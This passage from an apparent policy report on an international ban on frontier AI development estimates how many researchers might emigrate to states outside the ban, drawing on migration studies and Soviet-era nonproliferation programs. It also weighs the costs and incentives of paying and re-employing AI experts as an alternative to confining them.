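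Scher also points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer objections than intensive monitoring of people. Automated code review would not intrude on researchers' travel, friendships or families. It would not find an engineer working in secret elsewhere, but the authority could look for that engineer through tips and warrants without monitoring thousands of others.

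## Estimating how many researchers would move to states outside the ban

Personnel controls can drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. The earlier calculation assumed that 1% of experts would move to a state outside the ban each year, and migration studies can test that figure. They cover three kinds of loss:

- Researchers may leave before controls begin because they expect to lose the chance. Scholars have hardly measured this among scientists.
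- Researchers may leave despite the controls. Studies of inventors, Chinese-born scientists and AI researchers give some idea of how many.
- Foreign students and researchers may never come. Arrival figures and student surveys bear on this.

Many East Germans left before their government began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. About 19,000 went to the West in June and about 30,000 in July, amid rumors that the border would close. Governments would probably negotiate a development ban for months or years, which would give researchers plenty of warning. But leaving would be harder for them than taking a train across Berlin, as East Germans could, because they would usually need a visa and a job offer.

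### Inventors who left Michigan

A noncompete clause stops a former employee from working for a competitor, usually for a year or two. Michigan had refused to enforce these clauses since 1905, but in 1985 its legislators accidentally repealed that rule while rewriting antitrust law. Inventors in Michigan then faced a restriction they could escape by moving to California or one of nine other states that still limited enforcement.

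*Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used patent records to compare Michigan inventors with similar inventors in those ten states. It counted a move when an inventor's next patent listed a new employer and a new state. The share of Michigan patents that showed a move to a non-enforcing state rose from 0.24% before the change to 0.32% after it, while the share in the comparison states fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. Relative to the trend in those states, Michigan's share doubled.

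Several checks suggest that the law caused the change. Michigan inventors became less likely to move to states that enforced noncompetes. Marx and his coauthors found no significant effect when they pretended the law had changed in Ohio, or in 1984 or 1986, and they got similar results after excluding Michigan's declining industries. However, much of the doubling comes from a fall in the comparison states' rate, since Michigan's own rate rose by only a third. The percentages are also per patent, so they do not show what share of inventors left each year.

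The effect was strongest among the most valuable inventors. Relative to the comparison states, departures rose 187% among inventors with above-median citations and 46% among the rest. The gap was even wider between inventors with many collaborators and those with few. A ban's enforcers would worry most about AI researchers who are similarly well cited or have many collaborators.

Researchers under a ban would find it harder to leave than workers moving from Michigan to California, who need no visa or new language. But the researchers might have more reason to leave, because a ban could end a whole line of work, while a noncompete clause only delays a job with a competitor.

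In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. A 2006 survey by Aaron Levine in *Nature Biotechnology* suggested that such policies influenced where stem cell scientists looked for jobs. But scientists could still use private or state money, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for the field. Many could therefore avoid the limits without leaving the country, which AI researchers could not do under a national ban.

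### Fear and departures under the China Initiative

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Many of its academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than theft. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. The department dropped the program's name in early 2022.

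Xie and his coauthors surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Junior faculty and people with federal grants were more likely to consider leaving. The sample was not random, and Xie and his coauthors warn that its likely biases exaggerate the harm. Still, a program that charged two dozen scientists seems to have frightened far more people than it investigated. An AI authority that investigated researchers mainly by nationality could expect a similar reaction.

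Thinking about leaving is very different from leaving, and the same research also counted departures. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy, 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left for other countries between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, an average increase of about 10% a year.

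Much of that increase came before the China Initiative. Xie and colleagues tracked the institutions listed on 2.3 million papers and found that by 2018 returns to China were three to five times their 2005–2010 level. By 2021 they were five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. The initiative may well have sped up departures, but Chinese universities were also offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel. According to the survey paper, those who returned were a very small share of Chinese-American scientists and engineers.

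*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) makes a weaker argument about computer science. Of 1,078 professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half had joined the faculty after 2018, and the paper treats this as a sign that more experienced professors had left. But it also reports that the group was growing by around 10% a year, a rate that doubles its size in about seven years. About half its members would therefore be recent hires even if nobody had left.

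### One hundred AI researchers, six years later

The most relevant study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), followed individual AI researchers. It started with 675 who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 were in other countries.

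This works out to about 2.3% leaving each year, over a period that included most of the China Initiative and the whole pandemic. With only 100 people, the data are compatible with annual rates from about 1.3% to 3.8%.

If China joined the ban, the ten who went there would still be subject to it. Only the other three would count as possible losses, about 0.5% a year, and their new countries might join too. Three people are too few for a reliable rate, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on which countries take part.

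Even when few researchers move, those who do can include very capable people. Two of the ten returnees founded companies, and two took leading roles at large technology companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China in 2023 to start Moonshot AI. The company's Kimi models are among the best open-weight models.

The study may also understate how many researchers would leave under a ban. From 2019 to 2025 the United States offered many of the best jobs in frontier AI, and 41 of the 87 who stayed worked for American companies. A ban would abolish many of those jobs, and researchers who stayed for the work might then be more willing to leave, especially if a foreign government still offered it.

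### What happened to Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, the rocket expert whom American officials kept near Los Angeles for five years, had seemed likely to stay in the United States for good. He arrived from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and questioned German rocket engineers for the US military in 1945. He applied for citizenship in 1949, but the next year he lost his security clearance and tried to leave.

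Officials apparently hoped that Qian Xuesen's knowledge would be out of date by the time they released him. But he continued his theoretical work and in 1954 published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on control systems. The United States let him go in 1955, during talks with China about Americans held there. From 1956 he led China's new missile research academy. China fired its first ballistic missile in 1960 and tested one with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

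Qian's case shows that suspicion can drive out someone who had planned to stay, and that general expertise may outlast a long confinement, but not how often either happens. Historians remember Qian because his career was extraordinary. About 5,000 Chinese students were in the United States when the Communists took power in 1949, and most of them stayed.

It is also unclear how much later China would have built missiles without Qian. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, and China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Qian depended on a government with factories, as an AI researcher who moved abroad would depend on a host state with chips.

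### What the 89% fall measures

The most quoted recent figure on AI migration comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. The headline describes arrivals, but the chart beneath it shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall sharply even if arrivals fall only a little.

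Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the American net flow as 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025, a drop of 92% in three years. If the 89% fall since 2017 also refers to net flow, the 2017 figure was about 236. Net arrivals would then have risen for several years before falling, so the comparison with 2017 doesn't show how recent the fall is.

These values are 12-month averages and appear to count people per month. If so, the United States had a net gain of about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025, when it had 220,520 of the authors and inventors in the data. Stanford HAI also reports that both arrivals and departures are declining, which suggests that AI researchers are moving less.

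The data come from the company Zeki, which identified 658,000 people who had contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. The data cover 21 countries but not China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the two countries that matter most. They also rely on career profiles, which people often update late, so some 2025 moves in either direction may not have appeared yet.

The consulting firm BCG counts the wider AI workforce and gets a very different result. Its *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) reports that the United States gained 32,000 foreign AI workers over three years, about 7% of a workforce of 488,000. Most workers in this broader group would be of little use to a secret frontier project.

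Other evidence also suggests that fewer of the best students are coming to America. Sheehan and Zhuang note that American institutions employed or taught 59% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 but 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Some of this change reflects better opportunities in China rather than obstacles in America.

Visa rules may also discourage students. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, cites a survey about a proposed four-year limit on student visas. Among international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay, 18% said they would definitely not have chosen the United States under that rule, and another 31% said they probably would not have. Such answers may overstate what people would do. Early government data suggested a smaller drop in foreign enrollment in 2025 than the large one some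 observers had expected.

A student who stays in their home country is a loss to a development ban only if that country is outside it. The Gulf states are plausible destinations because they have money and want AI industries. In the Zeki data, Saudi Arabia gained about 37 people in 2025 and the United Arab Emirates about 31. Even if the data miss half of the true gain because of late updates, the total would be under 140 people, and few of them would have trained a frontier model.

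### Few places with enough chips

A researcher who wants to keep building frontier systems needs to work somewhere with thousands of advanced chips. The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, and one Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading AI chips. If the United States and China both joined a ban, it would cover most of the places where frontier researchers now work.

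Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by those two countries to attract nearly every other state. It could offer security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on states that refused to join. Members could also deny visas to anyone who worked on a banned project abroad. A researcher would then have to weigh the job against being unable to visit family or return to an ordinary career. A permanent visa ban could backfire, though, by giving people who regretted the move no reason to come home and tell inspectors about the project.

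Sanctions don't always work. North Korea tested nuclear weapons despite them, and an AI project would need less space and fewer unusual materials. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be less than 0.1% of the world's computing capacity, which was equal to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 16 H100s take two years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, as noted earlier, 10,000 could reach it in a little over a day. A determined state with one unmonitored cluster could therefore undo much of the benefit of closing every other destination.

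### A host that needs only a few dozen people

Kraus describes leading AI companies offering top researchers pay packages of more than $100 million, and one reported offer from Meta that could have been worth over $1 billion across six years. At $100 million each, hiring 30 researchers would cost $3 billion. The 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million at the price that Scher and colleagues give. An oil-rich state could afford both, though sanctions would raise the price of the chips.

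A ban would also make it cheaper for states outside it to recruit frontier researchers, who would no longer have competing offers from companies at home. Some would have lost most of their income. Governments enforcing the ban could pay them to do other work, but some would still move because they want to finish what they started or think the ban is wrong.

Skilled people can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. Kraus attributes much of DeepSeek's success to its staff, who made good use of relatively modest computing resources. A host that recruited such a team might not need the largest cluster, and a small team could pass on its know-how to local engineers.

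### An estimate for 20,000 researchers

The following estimate uses 20,000 covered persons, as in earlier examples, and counts only moves to states outside the ban. The yearly departure rate has three possible values:

- The low rate is 0.2%. It assumes that sanctions and a shortage of destinations cut departures to less than half of the 0.5% a year that went to countries other than China in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.
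- The middle rate is 1%. It doubles the 0.5%, because departures from Michigan doubled relative to other states when its law changed.
- The high rate is 5%. It roughly doubles the 2.3% who left for any country, on the assumption that a state outside the ban becomes as attractive as China was.

The other uncertain number is the share of covered persons who have helped train a frontier model. A share of 2% would be 400 people, close to the "hundreds" whom Scher and colleagues consider critical. A share of 25% would be 5,000, which matches their 2025 estimate for the technical staff of leading companies. The middle value of 10% is a guess.

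| Yearly departure rate | All departures per year | With frontier experience, if 2% have it | If 10% have it | If 25% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40 | 0.8 | 4 | 10 |
| 1% | 200 | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 250 |

In the middle case, 20 people with frontier experience leave each year, which is enough for the team in the earlier example if they all go to the same place. If only a quarter do, the team takes four years to assemble. The results range from fewer than one person a year to 250, so the middle case is too uncertain to serve as a forecast.

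The estimate depends most on the departure rate, which changes the result 25-fold from low to high, compared with 12.5-fold for the share with frontier experience. A government could measure that share before a ban by asking companies who had worked on their largest training runs, but it could not measure the departure rate in advance, because no country has ever closed down a field this lucrative while another country might keep it open. The number of covered persons matters much less. Adding 20,000 people from the edges of the field would double total departures but hardly change the number of people leaving who have frontier experience.

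The estimate assumes that experienced people leave at the same rate as everyone else, which the Michigan study gives reason to doubt. If they left at twice that rate, the middle case would rise from 20 a year to 40.

Early departures would add to this total. If 2% of the 20,000 left while governments were still negotiating, the ban would start with 400 researchers already outside it. In the middle case, 40 of them would have frontier experience, equal to two years of later departures. Exit controls introduced afterward could not bring them back. This is a reason to apply any controls soon after announcing them, although a rushed law would probably have worse safeguards.

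Foreign recruits put off by the rules would add little to research outside the ban until someone trained them. Suppose the controlled field recruits 1,000 people a year, half of them from abroad. If the rules put off 18% of the foreign recruits and a tenth of those go to a state outside the ban, that state would gain nine beginners a year.

The biggest weakness of any average rate is that recruiters do not choose people at random. A host that wanted 20 of the 400 most experienced researchers would need to persuade only one in twenty of them. If nobody else left that year, the departure rate for all 20,000 researchers would be 0.1%, half the low rate in the table. Officials watching total emigration could conclude that the controls were working while the host hired a complete team. They would learn more by tracking job offers to those 400 researchers and looking for unmonitored computing clusters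 where the researchers could work.

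## Paying and re-employing experts instead of confining them

Researchers who already have good work at home are harder for a state outside the ban to recruit. Governments can therefore try redirection, which means paying weapons experts to do peaceful work so they do not sell their skills. The largest attempt followed the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, when tens of thousands of weapons scientists lost much of their income just as leaving the country became easier.

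### Sixty-four missile specialists

Residents of the closed cities had put up with confinement partly because of good pay and full shops. After 1991, nuclear experts went months or longer without pay, according to the introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001). In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who directed the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself after failing to find money to pay his staff.

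*Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, published by CNS, a nonproliferation research center in California, describes how a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov approached specialists in the city of Miass in February 1992 to recruit them for North Korea. Most of them worked for the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for submarine-launched and Scud missiles. Rubtsov posed as a government official and offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*, a Russian security official said the bureau was short of money and its staff were interested. Ten of the specialists visited North Korea in August to check that the offer was genuine.

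On October 15 Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. They stopped a second group on November 5, which brought the total to 64. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months, then let them go back to Miass. Russia also expelled two North Korean diplomats and threatened to suspend relations until North Korea promised not to hire Russian experts.

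The police stopped the departure, but only eight months after the recruiting began. As of 2001, this was the only known attempt by a large group to leave. Knowledge may have reached North Korea anyway. *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (Schiller, 2019) concludes that Russian engineers appear to have worked on the program inside the country. A Washington Post story carried by IOL traces some North Korean missile designs to the Makeyev bureau, though the evidence is partly circumstantial.

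### Grants of $22 a day

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A similar center in Kyiv followed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains how the centers worked in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001):

1. Scientists proposed civilian research, such as a new cancer drug or a way to make reactors safer. Their own government had to approve the proposal and certify who had weapons expertise.
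2. The governments providing the money reviewed it. American officials generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team, and they rejected anything that might help a weapons program. They turned down a rocket for launching several satellites because it could also have launched several warheads.
3. The center's governing board approved the projects that the funders had chosen.
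4. The center paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian earned about $4.
5. Staff checked timesheets and reports, and visited each project at least once.

A scientist could bill at most 220 days a year, so a senior scientist could normally earn no more than about $4,800. Rubtsov's lowest offer was worth $18,000 a year. The ISTC never tried to match such offers, but it made staying in Russia bearable, which may have been enough to keep many people there.

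By early 2001 the two centers had employed about 21,000 senior weapons scientists. Estimates of the Soviet total range from 30,000 to 75,000, so the centers had reached between 28% and 70% of these scientists. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by December 2007 the ISTC alone had funded 2,578 proposals involving 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785.2 million. That is about $11,300 per participant, though many participants were junior staff or had no weapons background.

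### Who would work for a hostile state?

Tikhonov surveyed staff in five nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises, including one in Miass. In the nuclear cities, more than 62% of respondents earned less than $50 a month and 58% had to take second jobs. One respondent explained the appeal of a foreign employer by saying, "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

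In the nuclear cities, 14% of the experts wanted to work outside Russia, while 25% of the missile specialists wanted to emigrate and 21% said they would work in another country's military complex. But only 28% of the missile specialists needed second jobs, half the share in the nuclear cities, so poverty does not fully explain who wanted to leave. Residents of closed cities may have been more attached to their homes, or more careful about what they told surveyors.

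For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003, and asked directly about working in hostile states. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, an account of a lecture by Ball, puts the share at 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among those without. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing than their colleagues.

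Ball concluded that the grants work, and they may well have, but the survey cannot prove it. Scientists who win Western grants probably already have better careers and more Western friends. The interviewers also told people that the survey was evaluating Western programs, so grant holders had a reason to give answers that would keep the funding going.

The sample also left out some of the people who mattered most. Russia's atomic ministry refused access to its institutes, and the published results exclude all the closed weapons establishments. Interviewers replaced 130 of the selected scientists because those scientists were working abroad or in distant parts of Russia, so the survey missed some scientists who had already left.

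Even honest survey answers are a poor guide to how many scientists will go to work for a hostile state. A fifth of 30,000 senior weapons scientists would be 6,000 people willing to consider it, but the only known large group to try had 64. The comparison is crude because the survey came ten years after that attempt and covered different institutes, and some departures may have remained secret. Still, a scientist willing to consider such a job can take it only with an offer, a way out of the country and a willingness to live somewhere like Pyongyang.

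Answers about intentions are more useful for estimating how many people a recruiter could approach. If grants really cut the willing share from 25% to 12%, a recruiter looking at 30,000 scientists would have 3,600 candidates instead of 7,500. That might slow the recruitment of a large team, but the National Academies warned in discussing the ISTC that one or two people like the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs could do the damage.

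### Part-time peace work and missing weapons experience

About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the two centers in 2000, three-quarters of them for 100 days or fewer. GAO found that project agreements did not stop them from spending the rest of the year on weapons research for their own institutes, and that the centers could not monitor what else they did. The State Department replied that tracking people outside the projects would be impractical, and that it kept some contact with past and present participants.

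This gap was tolerable in Russia, which was lawfully keeping its nuclear weapons and needed people to maintain them. It would be serious under a development ban, because a researcher could work on a safety grant two days a week and train banned models on the other three. A program for AI researchers would need to offer full-time work to those of greatest concern.

Recipients can also pass on skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift toward training foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In 1998, for example, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg. A redirection contract for AI experts would have to cover teaching and remote consulting as well as foreign jobs.

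Other criticisms concern a separate US Energy Department program meant to reduce the danger from former Soviet weapons experts. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 projects and found that 54% of them claimed no weapons experience. This group received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The report also found that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, and so were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

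The Energy Department replied that its records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience. It added that projects sometimes needed younger scientists to succeed, and that including them helped attract older ones. GAO did not choose its projects at random, so the 54% may not hold for the whole program. Some participants may also have hidden their past, since three American laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law prohibited asking about it. But the department usually checked only the main scientists on each project, so it had little reason to trust its own figures.

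The department also had no plan for ending the program. A senior Russian atomic official told GAO that Russia's economy was strong and the scientists no longer posed a risk. In August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the ISTC. The withdrawal took effect in 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan. Its funders had always needed Russian permission to reach scientists, and four military biology institutes had never submitted a proposal. Foreign-run redirection programs therefore work only where the host government wants them, so they are a weak tool against a government with a secret AI project.

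### Iraqi scientists before and after the invasion

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 let weapons inspectors take Iraqi experts and their families abroad for interviews, so that the government could not punish them for telling the truth. By March 7, 2003, Hans Blix's team had asked 38 people for private interviews inside Iraq, and 10 had accepted on its terms, up from none in January. Blix planned to request interviews abroad soon, but the invasion began less than two weeks later, before any had taken place.

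The offer would have been hard to accept in any case. Someone who left with a spouse and children might still have had parents, brothers and cousins within the government's reach. Scher's proposal to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families would face the same problem.

After the invasion of Iraq, American officials worried that the country's weapons experts would sell their skills. The State Department set up a center in Baghdad that paid the experts stipends and looked for civilian work for them, but it probably supported no more than a few hundred people. The Energy Department extended its own program to Iraq and Libya in 2004. GAO found that 97% of the money the department spent on Libyan projects through May 2007 went to American laboratories for management and oversight, so a redirection program's budget is a poor measure of how much money the experts receive.

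### A budget for 5,000 AI experts

AI researchers cost far more to employ than Soviet physicists did. OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries that often exceed $300,000. The table shows the cost of a program for 5,000 people, the 2025 estimate of technical staff at leading companies, and compares one year's cost with the ISTC's total project spending through 2007.

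| Yearly pay per person | Basis | Cost per year | Multiple of total ISTC spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | Five times the average American wage, about the premium the ISTC paid in Russia | $1.75 billion | 2 |
| $1 million | A good salary and partial compensation for lost stock | $5 billion | 6 |
| $2 million | Roughly the salary and stock of an OpenAI employee | $10 billion | 13 |

Adjusting for inflation would roughly halve the multiples. But the frontier workforce has grown since 2025, and covering 20,000 people would quadruple the costs.

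The lowest figure may be the most realistic. A ban would abolish most of the jobs that pay $2 million, so a government would have to compete with ordinary software companies rather than today's AI laboratories. Many of the 5,000 also work in China, where pay is lower. Scher notes that developers could go on serving existing models under a ban, so unlike Soviet missile bureaus, they would still have paying customers and could keep some of their staff without public money.

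Outbidding a rich state would cost far more. In the earlier example, such a state hired 30 researchers at $100 million each. If a government did not know which 30 the state would choose and matched the offer for all 400 of the most experienced researchers, it would spend $40 billion. Redirection is therefore best at keeping people who would rather stay, as the ISTC did by paying $22 a day. It would do little to stop the few researchers a recruiter wanted most, or those who cared more about building superintelligence than about money.

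### Work that a ban would allow

Verification would be some of the most suitable work for former frontier researchers. Many of the tools in Scher's catalog are not yet ready to use, including methods for proving what data a model was trained on, automated code reviewers that cannot be tricked, and chips that show which model they are running. Inspection teams would also need people who can read training code and recognize a new method. The pretraining engineer from the earlier example would be better at this than almost any civil servant. Placing five resident auditors at each of 200 organizations would alone employ 1,000 people.

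Experts re-employed in verification learn where its gaps are. An auditor who later joined a secret project would know how to hide it, so this work would justify closer vetting than most. Safety research poses a similar problem because it keeps people skilled at handling large models.

Narrow applications, such as medical imaging or weather forecasting, carry less risk and could employ more people, since hospitals and companies would pay for the results. Researchers' frontier skills would slowly go out of date in these jobs, which many of them would dislike, though it would suit the ban's enforcers. A sensible program might offer verification and safety jobs to the few hundred people with the rarest skills and help most of the others find ordinary work.

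### Does payment reward people for being dangerous?

Paying experts because they could do harm looks uncomfortably like paying a ransom. It could also encourage people to acquire dangerous skills, exaggerate the ones they have, or hint that they are thinking of leaving. The young recruits at Russian institutes show that the concern about people acquiring such skills is real.

Restricting eligibility to people who worked on frontier models before governments announced the ban would remove most of that incentive, because nobody could qualify by starting such work afterward. Few people would have entered the field earlier just for the chance of redirection pay, given what AI companies already offer. Basing pay on a person's past role and current work, rather than foreign offers, would make threats to leave less profitable.

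There is also a case for paying frontier researchers whether or not they are dangerous, because they would lose their careers to a change in the law and not through any wrongdoing. Few people called it a ransom when Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004 and agreed to pay growers and quota owners about $10 billion.

Payment also helps the government identify experts, because a grant gives them a reason to come forward, while an exit ban gives them a reason to hide what they know. Some of those who come forward will have nothing dangerous to sell, as GAO found. But overpaying a harmless programmer is a less serious mistake than barring one from leaving the country, and it is much easier to correct.

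A government could combine the two approaches by holding back part of the pay, say $200,000 a year for five years, and releasing it only to people who had not worked for a state outside the ban. Anyone could still travel or emigrate, but someone who took a forbidden job would lose up to $1 million. That would not deter a researcher offered $100 million, but it might deter a colleague offered $500,000 whom the same recruiter also needs for a working team.
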